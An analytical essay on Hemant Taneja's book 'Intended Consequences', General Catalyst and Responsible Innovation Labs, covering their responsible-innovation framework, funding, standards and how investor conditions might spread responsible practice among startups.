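# Hemant Taneja's "Intended Consequences" and Responsible Innovation Labs' theory of change

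## Hemant Taneja, General Catalyst and the founding of Responsible Innovation Labs

Hemant Taneja is the chief executive of General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm. In *Intended Consequences* (2022), written with the technology journalist Kevin Maney, he argues that technology companies last longer and earn more when their founders design them from the outset to benefit society as well as shareholders. He calls this responsible innovation, a phrase academic researchers had already used in a broader sense. In 2021 Taneja and two former executives of the payments company Stripe launched a nonprofit, Responsible Innovation Labs, to make the practice normal among startups and the firms that fund them. The Labs later published voluntary commitments on AI.

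### How venture capital works

A venture capital firm buys stakes in young companies, mostly with money from limited partners, which are institutions such as university endowments and pension funds. They commit money to a fund for about ten years and let the firm choose the companies, which are called its portfolio companies. Startups rarely pay dividends, so the investors usually see a return only when a portfolio company sells itself to a larger one or lists its shares on a stock exchange. Until then, a large investor often takes a seat on the company's board, which appoints the chief executive and approves major decisions, so the firm has some influence over how the company grows.

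A venture fund can lose only what it invests in a company, but its possible gain is unlimited, and a few extreme successes tend to supply most of the profit. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *How David Tisch's BoxGroup turned a $750K bet on Cursor* that the investment firm BoxGroup put $750,000 into the company behind an AI coding tool and ended up with $1 billion. A fund that made a hundred investments of that size would spend $75 million, and one result like BoxGroup's would repay that thirteen times over even if the other ninety-nine companies failed. Investors therefore look for companies that could become enormous and press them to grow. A harm that surfaces late, or that falls on people who are neither customers nor shareholders, affects this calculation only if it lowers the price at which the investors eventually sell. Taneja's case rests on the belief that such harms do lower that price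 over a long enough period.

Taneja entered venture capital in the early 2000s. He had left a doctoral programme at MIT to start a mobile software company, sold it, and joined General Catalyst as an entrepreneur in residence, someone a firm hosts while they look for their next company. The firm has since invested in companies including Stripe, Airbnb, Snap, Grammarly and Warby Parker, according to Porchlight Books' *About Hemant Taneja*. In October 2026 it put $320 million into Otter.ai, the maker of an AI notetaker, as Dina (2026) reported in *Otter.ai raises $320M from General Catalyst for enterprise growth*. Some of the money General Catalyst manages belongs to universities, and in an interview at Stanford's business school that Luna (2024) published, Taneja said a firm must produce great returns before asking its limited partners to accept a new way of investing.

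### From *Unscaled* to *Intended Consequences*

Taneja's argument began as a theory about company size. *Unscaled* (2018) argued that the old advantages of size were disappearing because a startup could now rent the computing power, manufacturing, distribution and access to customers that a large corporation had to build. A small company could then tailor a product to each user and still reach a mass market. In *Build, Don't Break*, a talk at Stanford, Taneja (2021) pointed out the drawback of growing so quickly. A company can reach hundreds of millions of people within a couple of years, so its side effects become unmanageable before anyone has studied them.

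Taneja gives a second reason for care in the talk. When he started as an investor, technology companies sold tools that made doctors or teachers a little more efficient. By 2021 startups were running health services, schools and banks themselves. A game developer can test features on players and drop whatever fails, but testing features this way on a patient or a child learning to read could harm them.

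Two Silicon Valley habits stood in the way. Facebook printed the first, "Move fast and break things", on its office posters. O'Reilly's *Trust Us, It's Fixable*, the introduction to a later business book, describes the belief behind it, that companies must choose between making progress and taking care of people, and that invention inevitably does some damage. The second habit is the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can release to learn from real users. It belongs to the "lean startup" method, which Quartz explains as a cycle of building such products, running experiments, collecting data and changing course until customers want what the company makes. The method is a cheap way to find out whether people will buy a product, but it has no step for finding out how the product affects people who don't buy it.

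Taneja proposed replacing the minimum viable product with the minimum virtuous product, a first version that its makers have checked for likely effects on society. He explained the idea in an All Turtles podcast episode, *The Minimum Virtuous Product*, which also sorts the internet's harms into unintended consequences, intended and legal ones, and intended and illegal ones. His later work deals almost entirely with the unintended kind. In the 2021 talk, he compares Facebook's founders to the inventors of the internal combustion engine, who could not have known about climate change, and says that founders do not start out with bad intentions.

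An anecdote from Jon Zieger, who later co-founded the Labs with Taneja, complicates that picture. In Stanford eCorner's *What is Responsible Innovation?* (2021), Zieger recalls an Associated Press conference in 2008 or 2009 at which academics warned of "filter bubbles", which sort people into separate worlds of news. People from Google, Facebook and elsewhere discussed the problem, but the prevailing view was that it hardly mattered because most people got their news from papers and television. By his account, nobody intended the harm, but the academics foresaw it, and the companies had no particular reason to act on the warning. Zieger proposes that companies quantify a possible harm early and monitor it, even when they doubt it will become serious.

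Taneja had proposed much the same under the name "algorithmic canaries", meaning measurements that give early warning of a product's wider effects. By then he had made the argument to a business audience in a 2019 *Harvard Business Review* article, "The Era of 'Move Fast and Break Things' Is Over", which lists eight questions to ask of a new company. When he was asked in 2021 to pick the most important question, he instead grouped all eight under two headings, as Stanford eCorner's *Focus on Mindset and Mechanisms* (2021) records. Mindset covers whether founders, product teams and investors understand the change they are about to cause. Mechanisms are practical ways to keep short-term business decisions in line with society's long-term interests. Slightly reworded, these headings became the two pillars of *Intended Consequences*.

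The book also argues against the shareholder doctrine that the economist Milton Friedman set out in a 1970 essay for the *New York Times Magazine*. Friedman argued that executives work for the shareholders and owe them as much profit as law and ethical custom allow. On this view, an executive who spends company funds on social causes is spending other people's money. The publisher's summary, McGraw Hill's *Intended Consequences*, calls the doctrine "dead and buried". Taneja also rejects it in General Catalyst's *An Open Invitation to Embrace Responsible Innovation*, an essay he wrote shortly before the book came out.

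Taneja departs from Friedman less than he appears to. In the same essay, he calls himself a hard-core venture capitalist and argues for building responsibly because the best investments compound over long periods, which society allows only for companies that serve its long-term interests. If he is right, an executive who followed Friedman and served only the shareholders would run the company the same way. Friedman himself accepted that spending on a local community can serve a company's long-run interest. The two views differ only when a harmful product stays profitable for as long as its investors hold their shares. For that case, Taneja offers a forecast that the choice between doing good and making money is increasingly a false one, but he gives no rule for what an investor should do if the forecast is wrong.

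McGraw Hill published *Intended Consequences*, by Taneja and Maney, on January 25, 2022. Kenneth Chenault, the former chief executive of American Express who had become chairman of General Catalyst, is sometimes listed alongside them, but the book's credits show that he wrote the foreword. Taneja, Maney and General Catalyst LLC jointly hold the copyright (Taneja and Maney, 2022), so the firm is part-owner of the book that lays out its chief executive's philosophy.

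### The founding of the Labs

Zieger had been Stripe's general counsel, its most senior lawyer. He left at the beginning of 2020 and started talking to former colleagues who, like him, had profited from the technology industry and disliked where it was heading. Their first plan was to reach companies while they were very young, when a business model is still easy to change. This quickly proved difficult, because founders told Zieger that they cared about the subject but had little time for anything that would not help them grow faster. Hiring a diverse team was the usual exception, because they were hiring anyway.

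So the Labs turned to older companies, from two or three years before a stock market listing to shortly after it. These companies were past the early struggle to survive and employed lawyers and personnel chiefs who had time for such questions. Zieger hoped to adapt the resulting tools for younger companies later. The change of plan is still awkward for Taneja's thesis, because he advises building responsibility in from the start, and the youngest companies were the least able to do so.

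In the summer of 2021, Zieger said the Labs' first project concerned "platform governance", meaning who may use an online service and when the company may remove them. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6 of that year, many companies had found that their policy on this was only a sentence or two in the terms of service. General Catalyst introduced Zieger to its portfolio companies, so he had far fewer cold emails to send.

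The third co-founder was Diede van Lamoen, formerly Stripe's head of international business. All three knew one another through General Catalyst's early investment in Stripe. Responsible Innovation Labs launched publicly in late 2021. Taneja announced that he was co-founder and chair of the advisory board, that General Catalyst was a founding partner, and that all proceeds from the book would go to the Labs. The longer-term plan was to write standards for responsible companies and persuade investors to apply them.

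On June 13, 2022, Responsible Innovation Labs (2022) announced that its advisory board had ratified a charter built on five pillars: economic opportunity and inclusion; the environment; diversity and the workforce; data privacy, safety and security; and "intentionality and impact". Forty organisations joined as members and committed to the charter. General Catalyst's published list includes well-known venture capital firms such as Bessemer, Khosla Ventures, Lux and Thrive, and the managers of the Oxford and Princeton endowments, which are limited partners.

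Working groups of members were to produce standards by the end of 2022, but that schedule slipped. The Labs' 2022 tax filing, written in 2023 and reproduced by Intellispect, mentions no finished standards, only a set for AI due in late 2023.

### Money and independence

The Labs is a small organisation. ProPublica's *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc* gives these figures from its tax filings:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
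|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $614,060 | $289,216 | $324,844 |
| 2022 | $353,253 | $620,151 | $57,946 |
| 2023 | $981,435 | $832,493 | $206,888 |
| 2024 | $2,490,600 | $1,136,191 | $1,561,297 |

Revenue over the four years was about $4.4 million, roughly a seventieth of what General Catalyst put into Otter.ai in one deal. Nearly all of it was donations, and the 2022 filing shows no membership dues. The filings lump donations together, so they don't show how much the book brought in or whether General Catalyst gave money directly.

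Large foundations supplied much of the Responsible Innovation Labs funding that can be traced. The MacArthur Foundation gave $400,000 over two years from 2023 for general running costs (*Responsible Innovation Labs*). The Ford Foundation has given $1.5 million in four grants. It gave $250,000 in March 2023 through another charity, the Hopewell Fund (*Core support for Responsible Innovation Labs*), and $250,000 directly that August (*General support to advance responsible innovation*). It gave another $500,000 in March 2024 and the same amount in March 2025, to last until December 2026.

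Taneja's family foundation has given $250,000, according to Impala's *Taneja Family Foundation c/o Hemant Taneja Director*. Much of the jump in revenue in 2024 came from one grant of more than $1 million. Impala's *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc* does not name the grant's donor, but lists Pivotal Philanthropies Foundation, Ford and Taneja's foundation as that year's donors. Since the other two gave less, Pivotal is the most likely source.

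The Labs is legally separate from General Catalyst, and its traceable foundation money comes mostly from elsewhere, but the two are otherwise very close. Taneja, General Catalyst's chief executive, co-founded the Labs, sits on its board without pay and chaired its advisory board. Eight of the fifteen advisers named in June 2022 had ties to the firm. Three worked there (Taneja, Chenault and Ken Frazier, the former head of Merck), and five ran companies it had backed or helped to create (Cityblock, Warby Parker, Guild Education, Gusto and Transcarent). At least eight of the forty founding members were also companies that the firm had backed or helped to create. Transcarent's website marks the charter announcement, *Responsible Innovation Labs Publishes Charter and Welcomes Leading Investors and Tech Companies* (2022), as "Released by General Catalyst". Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview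 Responsible AI Coalition* lists Taneja and two of his colleagues from the firm as members of the AI working group that the Labs assembled in 2023. Praise from either organization for the other's methods is therefore weak evidence that those methods work.

Day-to-day management passed to outsiders. Jama Adams ran the Labs as interim director, and Gaurab Bansal took over as executive director in September 2023. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Responsible Innovation Labs* includes a statement the organisation wrote after Bansal arrived. In it, the organisation said it was still working out its business model and described a larger board with stronger financial oversight as a future opportunity. The filing for 2024 lists the same three founders, Zieger, van Lamoen and Taneja, and no new directors.

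## How Intended Consequences says a responsible company is built

*Intended Consequences* says a responsible company needs both a mindset and a mechanism. The mindset is the company's intention to do good and to last, and the mechanism is the business model and the measures that reward people inside the company for acting on that intention. Taneja wants founders to settle both before the company grows, because he thinks a business model soon becomes too hard to change.

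### Mindset and the minimum virtuous product

Taneja's main advice on mindset is to "plan to endure". In a book extract published by the trade website 3D InCites, he argues that founders who expect their company to last will think harder about which problems to solve and how things could go wrong. He says leadership teams should keep asking what the company must do to survive for decades, what harm its product might cause once in use, and what culture would lead later generations of staff to honour the founders' intentions. In his essay for General Catalyst, he adds that they should ask who will benefit from the product and who will lose out.

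These questions apply first to the minimum virtuous product, the checked first version that a startup releases. On the All Turtles podcast, Taneja named accountability, explainability and transparency as the principles to build in from the start. For software that screens loan applications, this would mean that someone at the company is accountable for the software's decisions, that the company can explain a refusal, and that applicants know an algorithm is used to assess them. Taneja told the investor Elad Gil, in *Scaling responsibly, for your users and the world*, that founders should serve customers responsibly from the first version even if the company grows more slowly.

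The three principles cover only part of what "virtuous" suggests. A gambling app could publish its odds, explain every payout and answer for its mistakes, and still ruin some of its customers. Whether it ruins them depends largely on how it makes money.

### Mechanism

A company that earns more by doing harm will sooner or later have to choose between its income and its intentions. Taneja expects it to choose income, because "in market capitalism, financial results almost always trump good intentions". He thinks most earlier calls for corporate social responsibility failed to deal with this because they relied on goodwill. He recommends choosing a business model in which the company earns more when its product does good.

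Taneja's example of a bad business model is advertising, which he called misaligned in his 2021 talk because one group pays for the service and another uses it. Healthcare is worse because the person who benefits, the organisation that pays and the one that decides are often all different. Livongo, a diabetes company that Taneja helped to found, avoided this problem by selling to employers that cover their workers' medical costs themselves. These employers save money when a worker with diabetes stays healthy, so they have a reason to pay for a service that works.

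The book also compares two companies that sold payroll and personnel software to small businesses. In an excerpt, *The Era of Blitzscaling Is Over* (2022), Taneja explains that Zenefits gave its software away and earned commissions on the health insurance it sold to users. To keep growing, its staff had to push policies that customers might not need. Between 2014 and 2015, its annual recurring revenue rose from $1 million to $20 million. Then regulators found that it had let unlicensed brokers sell insurance, and fined it nearly $9 million. The chief executive resigned, the company's valuation halved, and almost half the staff lost their jobs. Gusto, a General Catalyst portfolio company, charged a subscription from the start, so customers who got nothing from the service could cancel. It grew more slowly than Zenefits, but by 2020 investors valued it at $4 billion.

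This comparison covers only two companies, and an investor in the one that did better chose it. It also concerns harm to customers, who can leave. The book's key consequence indicators (KCIs) are meant to draw attention to effects on people outside the business, who can't avoid harm by cancelling a subscription. McGraw Hill gives three examples of what a KCI might measure: how a product changes its customers' energy use, whether rich and poor people use it equally, and whether it solves the social problem it was built for.

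For AI products, Taneja wants companies to track warnings from algorithmic canaries as KCIs. In the excerpt *AI Gone Wild* (2022), a canary is a second AI system that monitors the first for signs of harm in more data than any person could read. His examples of what can go wrong include a camera system at a Scottish football ground that mistook a bald referee's head for the ball, and translation software that tended to make "cleaner" feminine and "engineer" masculine when translating English into German or French. In the interview with Gil, he says a canary should also flag automated sales software that stops showing a product to some groups of people, or managers who judge older workers in different language from younger ones.

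Taneja cites Grover as evidence that engineers can build canaries. The program distinguished human-written news from machine-written news with 92% accuracy, which its makers could measure because the task has a right answer. He also wants canaries to detect inequality and social isolation, but someone must first decide what levels of these are unacceptable. Taneja acknowledges that the industry still needs a shared view of what canaries should guard against.

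### When measurement is enough

Academics warned about filter bubbles around 2008, when Facebook could still have chosen a business model that did not depend on keeping users engaged. In the talk published by Stanford eCorner, Zieger suggests that if companies had started measuring the problem then, they might have prevented the splintering of news, or at least managed it much earlier, though he grants that nobody can know. The timing matters to him because incentives become harder to change as a company builds whole businesses around its model and makes promises to investors.

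By the book's reasoning, a metric for filter bubbles would probably have changed little by itself. If Facebook had found that filter bubbles were spreading and that they kept people on the site, it would have had to choose between its income and its intentions. The metric could have helped most if Facebook had had it early enough to change how it made money.

An invented example illustrates the difference between measuring a harm and paying for it. A startup sells employers an AI tool that screens job applications. Its KCI shows that the tool wrongly denies interviews to 6% of qualified applicants from one group and 2% from another. Closing the gap would cost $20,000 a month.

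If the startup only reports the gap, the repair brings in no money. Now suppose its contract with a large customer promises a $50,000 refund for any month in which the gap is wider than one percentage point. The monthly effect on the startup's income is then:

| | Leaves the gap | Closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| KCI only | $0 | −$20,000 |
| KCI and refund clause | −$50,000 | −$20,000 |

With the refund clause, closing the gap saves $30,000 a month, so a manager who cares only about profit would do it. But the saving depends on the customer finding out about the gap. If the probability of that is *p*, leaving a wide gap costs an average of $50,000 × *p*, which is more than the repair costs only when *p* is above 40%. So the KCI still matters under the contract, provided the customer can check it. The customer must also want the clause. An employer that fears a discrimination lawsuit has a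 good reason to ask for it, but that reason comes from the law.

### Growth, culture and governance

Taneja believes each company has its own best growth rate, set by how fast it can hire and train people and how complicated its service is to deliver. In *Forget Hyper-Growth. Let's Learn to Scale Ethically* (2022), he rejects two common reasons for growing faster. One is that the first company to enter a market wins, but Google was not the first search engine. The other is that one company takes nearly the whole market. He accepts that this often happened with social networks, which people join because others have, but thinks insurance, healthcare and banking have room for many firms.

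Gusto decided how fast to grow by watching its customers' experience, its employees' morale and the cost of winning and serving each customer. It took bad results on any of these as a signal to slow down, and very comfortable results as a signal that it could grow faster. The method is practical, but all three checks concern the company and the people it deals with directly, so they would not reveal harm to anyone else.

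The pace that the book warns about has since become common. TBPN Digest's *Hemant Taneja on AI-era growth rates* (2025) summarises an interview in which Taneja described companies growing from $1 million to $15–20 million in recurring revenue at a speed that would once have been exceptional. Fast growth does not prove that a company is cutting corners as Zenefits did, but it does leave less time for the checks.

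As the company grows, the founders have to pass the method on to others. According to the chapter opening reproduced in O'Reilly's *Culture and Governance*, culture preserves the mindset by spreading it among employees and driving away those who reject it. The board protects the mechanism, and its members must understand the business model, the canaries and the metrics, and defend them under pressure.

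Some of that pressure will come from the investors on the board. Taneja therefore tells founders to choose investors who share their mindset and to keep reminding those investors of it. Only founders with several funding offers can choose their investors this way.

### The compounding argument

All of this costs time and money, so Taneja needs a reason for investors to want it. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

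1. The best investments keep compounding for decades.
2. Society lets a company compound for decades only if the company serves society's long-term interests.
3. Investors who want the best returns should therefore back companies that benefit society.

The arithmetic behind the first premise is compound growth. A stake that grows by 25% a year is worth about nine times its original value after ten years and about 87 times after twenty.

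Even if both premises are true, they imply only that a company must benefit society to achieve lasting success, and a company that does so can still fail. The book fills this gap with a claim about demand. In the opening of its third chapter, on O'Reilly's site, Taneja writes that the hardest social problems are often the most explosive business opportunities, and cites Tesla's rewards for reducing carbon emissions. His first chapter goes further, declaring that investing for returns and investing for good "are now the same thing" (O'Reilly). The argument does not support a claim that strong, but Taneja has kept to it. In *General Catalyst, Four Books, Ten Years and Lots of Billions*, Maney lists the nine principles of his and Taneja's 2025 book, *The Transformation Principles*, and one is that the choice between impact and returns is false.

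*Intended Consequences* was a *Wall Street Journal* bestseller, but serious reviews are hard to find. Kate Clark, who profiled Taneja for *The Information*, wrote that his philosophy had "roiled his industry". Much of the material for testing the book's argument comes from Taneja's own examples.

One difficulty is that investors can profit by selling early. Zenefits' valuation rose from $500 million to $4.5 billion in the year before its troubles became public. An investor who bought at the lower valuation and sold at the higher one would have made about nine times their money and left the buyer with the loss from the later collapse. The same problem can arise without a scandal. Livongo merged with the telehealth company Teladoc in 2020 at a valuation of about $18 billion, when it served half a million of the more than 35 million Americans with diabetes and other chronic conditions. In Goldman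 Sachs' *General Catalyst CEO Hemant Taneja on mission-driven investing* (2023), Taneja said he had very mixed feelings about the merger. They had sold at the peak and made a great deal of money, but he thought Livongo could have become much bigger and done far more good.

Taneja replies that investors should hold their stakes for longer, a change McKinsey's *The Exchange* calls moving "from exit to endurance". He wants a venture capital firm to support a company from its first days until well after it goes public, using money from limited partners who are willing to wait. But he also says that ordinary venture funds last ten years, while problems such as healthcare take thirty to fifty. By his reasoning, then, most of the returns would arrive after an ordinary fund has closed.

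Harmful companies that stay profitable are harder to explain. Taneja concedes that irresponsible innovation sometimes works, as it did for Uber, which entered cities without permission and relied on its popularity to protect it. He says that Uber "got lucky" and that companies that take such gambles usually lose. This is a good warning for a founder, who has only one company, but a venture fund owns stakes in dozens and may do very well if one reckless company succeeds as Uber did.

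The book contains larger counterexamples. O'Reilly's *Stewardship and Antitrust*, which opens another chapter, names Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon as trillion-dollar monopolies and calls monopolies corrosive for the economy and dangerous for society. If that is right, society has let several dangerous companies compound for a long time. Taneja's point that newer markets have room for many firms may explain why there will be fewer such giants in future, but it does not explain why society tolerated the existing ones. For those, he proposes a new competition policy, which only governments can enforce.

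"Society lets" could refer to customers, employees or regulators. Customers can leave a harmful company and employees can quit, but they have to notice the harm and care about it first. In the Zenefits story, regulators fined the company and charged it with misleading investors. In a passage on AI headed "Get Responsible or Get Regulated", the book cites a 2021 warning from the US Federal Trade Commission that biased algorithms could break consumer protection law. Taneja's case for self-restraint relies heavily on the threat of regulatory action.

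Yet he doubts that regulators can do the job. In his General Catalyst essay, he argues that they lack the technical understanding and access to information, and that they can see little in a room full of servers. He told Gil that less regulation means more innovation. He reconciles these views by proposing that companies monitor their own algorithms, share what they find and earn regulators' trust, so that governments see less need for new rules. This could work as long as regulators can step in when a company breaks that trust. If they can't, a company loses little by ignoring harm to people who are neither its customers nor its staff.

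### Responsible innovation as academics use it

Scholars of responsible innovation start from a different problem, which is how innovation is governed. *Responsible innovation* (Valdivia and Guston, 2015) presents the approach as a way to reform that governance, distinct from both freeing the market and regulating technologies before they exist. A well-known version has four parts. Anticipation means thinking early about what a technology might do. Reflexivity means innovators examine their own aims and assumptions. Inclusion means bringing other people into the discussion, and responsiveness means changing course because of what they say.

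Taneja's framework is one of dozens in the field. *Responsible innovation scholarship* (Fisher, Smolka and colleagues, 2024) surveyed just over 300 articles from ten years of the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* and found that the concept of responsible innovation is still contested. One definition it quotes centres on including public values in technology development early enough and to an adequate degree.

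Taneja's method includes plenty of anticipation, through its questions for leaders and its canaries. Gusto's readiness to slow down is a kind of responsiveness, and his advice on mindset involves some reflexivity. He differs from the academics on inclusion. He tells founders to understand everyone their company affects, but he leaves the decisions to founders, investors and board members.

In the hiring example, the startup and the employer agree between themselves that a one-percentage-point gap is acceptable. An academic in this field would ask whether job applicants had any say in that figure, or in whether software should screen them at all. Consulting them would take time, and the articles Fisher and colleagues surveyed include work on how hard such deliberation is in particular settings. It would be harder still for the busy founders Zieger met.

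## How investors are meant to spread responsible practice among startups

*Intended Consequences* only gives advice, which a founder short of time can ignore. Responsible Innovation Labs therefore looked to investors. A startup that needs money has to meet its investors' conditions, so if enough investors asked for responsible practice, founders would have to make time for it. At Stanford in September 2021, Jon Zieger explained the Labs' theory of change, the steps by which they hoped to bring this about.

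### From good practice to a condition of funding

Technology companies already faced some pressure to behave well. Employees protested, and some investors asked about environmental, social and governance (ESG) standards. In the talk that Stanford eCorner published, Zieger says this pressure rarely led to lasting change, because it did not suit companies built on new technology and because private companies disclose so little. He wanted to get these scattered demands pulling in the same direction. The plan had five steps:

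1. The Labs collects the best current practice from founders, outside experts and published research.
2. It turns what it learns into tools that managers can use, and tries them out with companies.
3. It develops the tools into standards.
4. Investors apply the standards when they decide which startups to fund, and larger companies apply them when they decide which startups to buy.
5. These checks make companies' conduct more visible, which drives further improvement.

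The tools would fill a gap that Zieger called a "last mile problem". Academics and nonprofits had plenty of good ideas, but few reached the founders who make the decisions. He borrowed his method from Patrick Collison, Stripe's co-founder, who took hard problems to the best people he could find and then made up his own mind. By the time of the talk, the Labs had held about a hundred conversations with founders.

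Such conversations can show what respected companies do but not whether it works, so a standard based on common practice could spread useless habits as easily as good ones. Zieger said researchers still had an enormous number of unanswered questions about how practice relates to outcomes. He gave the example of performance reviews, which largely determine pay and promotion at technology companies, though few people measure their results.

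He named two measures of success. One was the number of companies using the Labs' frameworks, though he was happy for them to use someone else's. The other, which he thought might matter more, was whether investors made the standards a condition of funding. He called venture capital "the gasoline in the engine" of the innovation economy. Both measures suit a new organisation because it can count them, but they wouldn't show whether products had become less harmful.

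### Two early setbacks

The Labs first tried to work through limited partners, the investors who supply venture capital firms with money. Because firms depend on that money, limited partners could press them to press founders. Zieger said that this turned out "not to be super fruitful", but he did not list the reasons. One likely obstacle is that the most successful funds can choose their limited partners, so an endowment that sets conditions may lose its place to one that doesn't.

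Some limited partners were interested in responsible innovation. Princeton's endowment, which joined the Labs in 2022, was General Catalyst's lead investor, and in the Goldman Sachs interview Taneja credits its longtime head with guiding the firm's development. But joining a nonprofit is easier than refusing to invest in a successful fund, and Taneja was still trying to persuade limited partners at the end of that year. In a letter to them, which Newcomer (2022) published in *General Catalyst CEO Hemant Taneja Tells LPs*, he wrote that the venture business had "not risen to the occasion" and questioned the idea that a venture capitalist's only job is to deliver strong returns. Newcomer replied that many venture capitalists do think that is their only job.

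The other setback was that early-stage founders lacked time, which had led the Labs to turn to older companies with staff to spare. This was a dilemma for the whole plan, because outsiders can change a company most when its founders have the least time for them. Zieger said that founders shape a company's incentives for a while, but later act under the influence of those incentives.

Older companies preparing to list their shares also had their own motive, because they knew public investors would ask about subjects such as diversity and they needed answers. This gave them a stronger reason to write a policy than to give up a profitable line of business.

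Zieger's experience at Stripe suggests that a young company will pay attention to responsible practice when its growth depends on it. Stripe moved other people's money, so it knew it would eventually need a licence. When the company was about two years old, Zieger's team hired a hospitality suite at the regulators' annual conference, invited them in and explained what Stripe did. The founders took a long view, but they also needed the regulators' approval to grow. A condition set by an investor could have the same effect on a founder who couldn't get the money elsewhere.

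### What became of the Labs' plan

Responsible Innovation Labs made the most progress on the tools. Its *Resources* lists guides to issues that worried startups at the time, including the war in Ukraine, changes to abortion law, carbon accounting, the banking crises of 2023 and the 2024 elections. The voluntary AI commitments of November 2023 came closest to a standard that investors could apply.

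In *A better way to build*, a proposal for a conference session after those commitments, Adams described the organisation's work as improving "norms, incentives, and behaviors". The proposal mentions more than 100 signatories but names only one startup that had used the framework, Humanitas, which makes AI tools for nonprofits. Zieger's first measure was the number of companies using the Labs' frameworks, which the number of signatories does not establish.

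In 2025 the Startups and Society Initiative, a group that made free tools for founders, merged into the Labs. The two had already co-hosted a summit for more than 700 people. In its announcement, the Initiative said the Labs helps founders make better decisions faster through "coaching, practical frameworks, and community". It also invited readers to a September summit and mentioned plans for a consortium of startups. The slogan was that speed with intention beats speed alone, a response to founders who put growth first.

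The announcement does not mention investors using standards to decide what to fund. Coaching reaches founders who are already willing, whereas Zieger's funding condition would also have applied to unwilling founders. The Labs' activity in 2026 is hard to establish. At the end of 2025, the newest item on its resources page was "Growth, for Good", an essay from that June, although its latest Ford grant runs until December 2026.

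### A founder with other offers

Suppose ten firms want to invest in a startup, and four of them require it to meet a standard of responsible practice. A founder who dislikes the standard can turn those four down and still have six offers.

The four firms have more influence over a founder who has fewer offers. The table shows the chance that all of a founder's offers come with the condition, if the offers come at random from a market of ten firms.

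| Offers received | 4 of 10 firms apply it | 7 of 10 apply it | 9 of 10 apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 3% | 29% | 70% |
| 5 | 0% | 8% | 50% |

If four of the ten firms apply the criterion, a founder with one offer has a 40% chance of having to comply, while a founder with five offers can always avoid it. Even if nine firms apply it, a founder with five offers can avoid it half the time. Founders with many offers tend to run the companies that investors expect to become enormous, and harm from those companies would spread furthest. A criterion that only some firms apply therefore binds mainly the startups whose harm would spread least.

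However, founders value some investors' offers more than others. If a founder thinks General Catalyst's help makes its offer worth $2 million more than the next best one, the firm can impose a condition that costs up to $2 million to meet without losing the deal. A firm with a strong reputation can therefore impose a condition even if its rivals don't, but it gives up part of its advantage over them.

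Startups also raise money several times. A founder who avoids the criterion in the first round may face it later, when the company needs hundreds of millions of dollars and fewer firms can invest that much.

Customers and acquirers can enforce the norm even if no investor does. An employer can refuse to buy hiring software that nobody has tested for bias, and the founder can't avoid this by switching investors. Acquirers, whom Zieger included in his plan, can have a similar effect through the price they pay. Suppose a startup hopes to sell for $100 million, and half of its likely buyers would pay $10 million less without proof of such tests. Skipping the tests costs the startup $5 million on average, so spending $1 million on them is worthwhile even if no investor asks for it. Buyers would pay less because they would inherit the lawsuits and fines, so they have much less reason to cut their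 price for a harm that nobody can sue over.

Other attempts to change venture capital through pledges suggest that getting signatures is much easier than getting investors to change their contracts. By March 2024, 748 investors and startup leaders had signed a pledge to make mental health a business priority, Fortune (2024) reported. The organisers then asked venture capital firms to add a mental health clause to their term sheets, which set out the main terms of an investment, and twelve signed up as founding adopters. Twelve out of 748 is not a fair adoption rate, because many of the signatories were founders with no term sheets to change. But the clause was easy to adopt, since it let founders spend some of the investment on their own care and nobody would choose a rival investor to avoid it.

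The investment firm Obvious Ventures instead created a separate term sheet for values. According to the firm's *Introducing the World Positive Term Sheet*, the term sheet helps founders and investors agree early on what the company stands for, but the firm does not intend it to affect the legal investment documents, except for one type of company. The term sheet may prevent misunderstandings between people who already agree, but it gives an investor little to rely on when a founder changes course.

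### General Catalyst as a test

General Catalyst should be the investor most likely to apply the criterion. Its chief executive wrote the book and co-founded the Labs, and he urged venture capitalists to use their "influence" and "leverage" over startups in his December 2021 essay, which the firm published. The firm is also large enough for its choice to matter, with more than $43 billion under management and over 900 portfolio companies by late 2025, according to its website.

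Taneja told Goldman Sachs in 2023 that his firm asks what harm a company could cause as it develops, intended or not, and what kind of governance would prevent it. In the Stanford interview that Luna published in 2024, he said that a head of responsible innovation reviews every company before the firm invests. The interviewer added that the firm had set this rule in a way that let the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, act if the firm broke it. Taneja did not dispute this and replied that "talk is cheap". Such a rule could discourage the firm from skipping a review, but it would not stop the firm from reviewing a harmful company and investing anyway.

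Taneja's colleagues worried about how a founder with six other offers would react. They asked whether the reviews would become bureaucratic, and whether the most ambitious founders would mistake General Catalyst for an impact investor, one that puts social benefit ahead of profit. Taneja responded by changing the language. He told the Stanford audience that the firm doesn't use the term "responsible innovation" with healthcare founders or the youngest founders, and instead discusses the issues they care about. This makes sense for winning deals, and founders can adopt a practice without knowing its name, but avoiding the term makes it harder for them to recognise a shared norm and ask other investors about it.

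Taneja describes the process in most detail for defence investments. Before investing in the weapons maker Anduril, the firm's partners met several times in a week and wrote an ethics memo. Taneja argued that refusing to invest in defence would be irresponsible because democracies need to defend themselves. He thought the important question was which countries end up with the technology. The partners argued less about Helsing, a European military AI company, because its founders had already thought about which nations they would sell to. The firm clearly took the question seriously, but it invested in both companies.

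In May 2026 General Catalyst advertised its standards in a video that parodies Apple's old "Mac vs. PC" commercials. One character is called GC. The other, called VC, resembles Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the rival firm Andreessen Horowitz. VC offers GC a share in a startup that makes robot dogs to replace real ones. GC hesitates, saying "we actually have a really high bar around responsibility for these things". VC then kicks the dog, which chases him off the screen.

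TechCrunch replied, in *General Catalyst posted VC rage bait and it worked, especially on a16z*, that Andreessen's firm does back controversial companies, but that the same could be said of General Catalyst. It named Anduril, Percepta (which rebuilds organisations' operations around AI) and Polymarket (where people bet on events). Three investments do not prove that General Catalyst has no standards, and the article does not explain what is wrong with any of the companies. The Anduril memo suggests that General Catalyst sometimes approves a controversial company after a real argument, but outsiders cannot judge how strict its standards are by looking only at the companies it approved.

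Andreessen called the advertisement "smarmy" and joked that his own firm's next campaign would be "We're the VC who doesn't sneer at your idea". In making this charge of condescension, he was also making a sales pitch, inviting founders who resent being judged to take one of the six other offers, as Taneja's colleagues had feared. The Information's earlier profile of Taneja had reported jeers from other investors.

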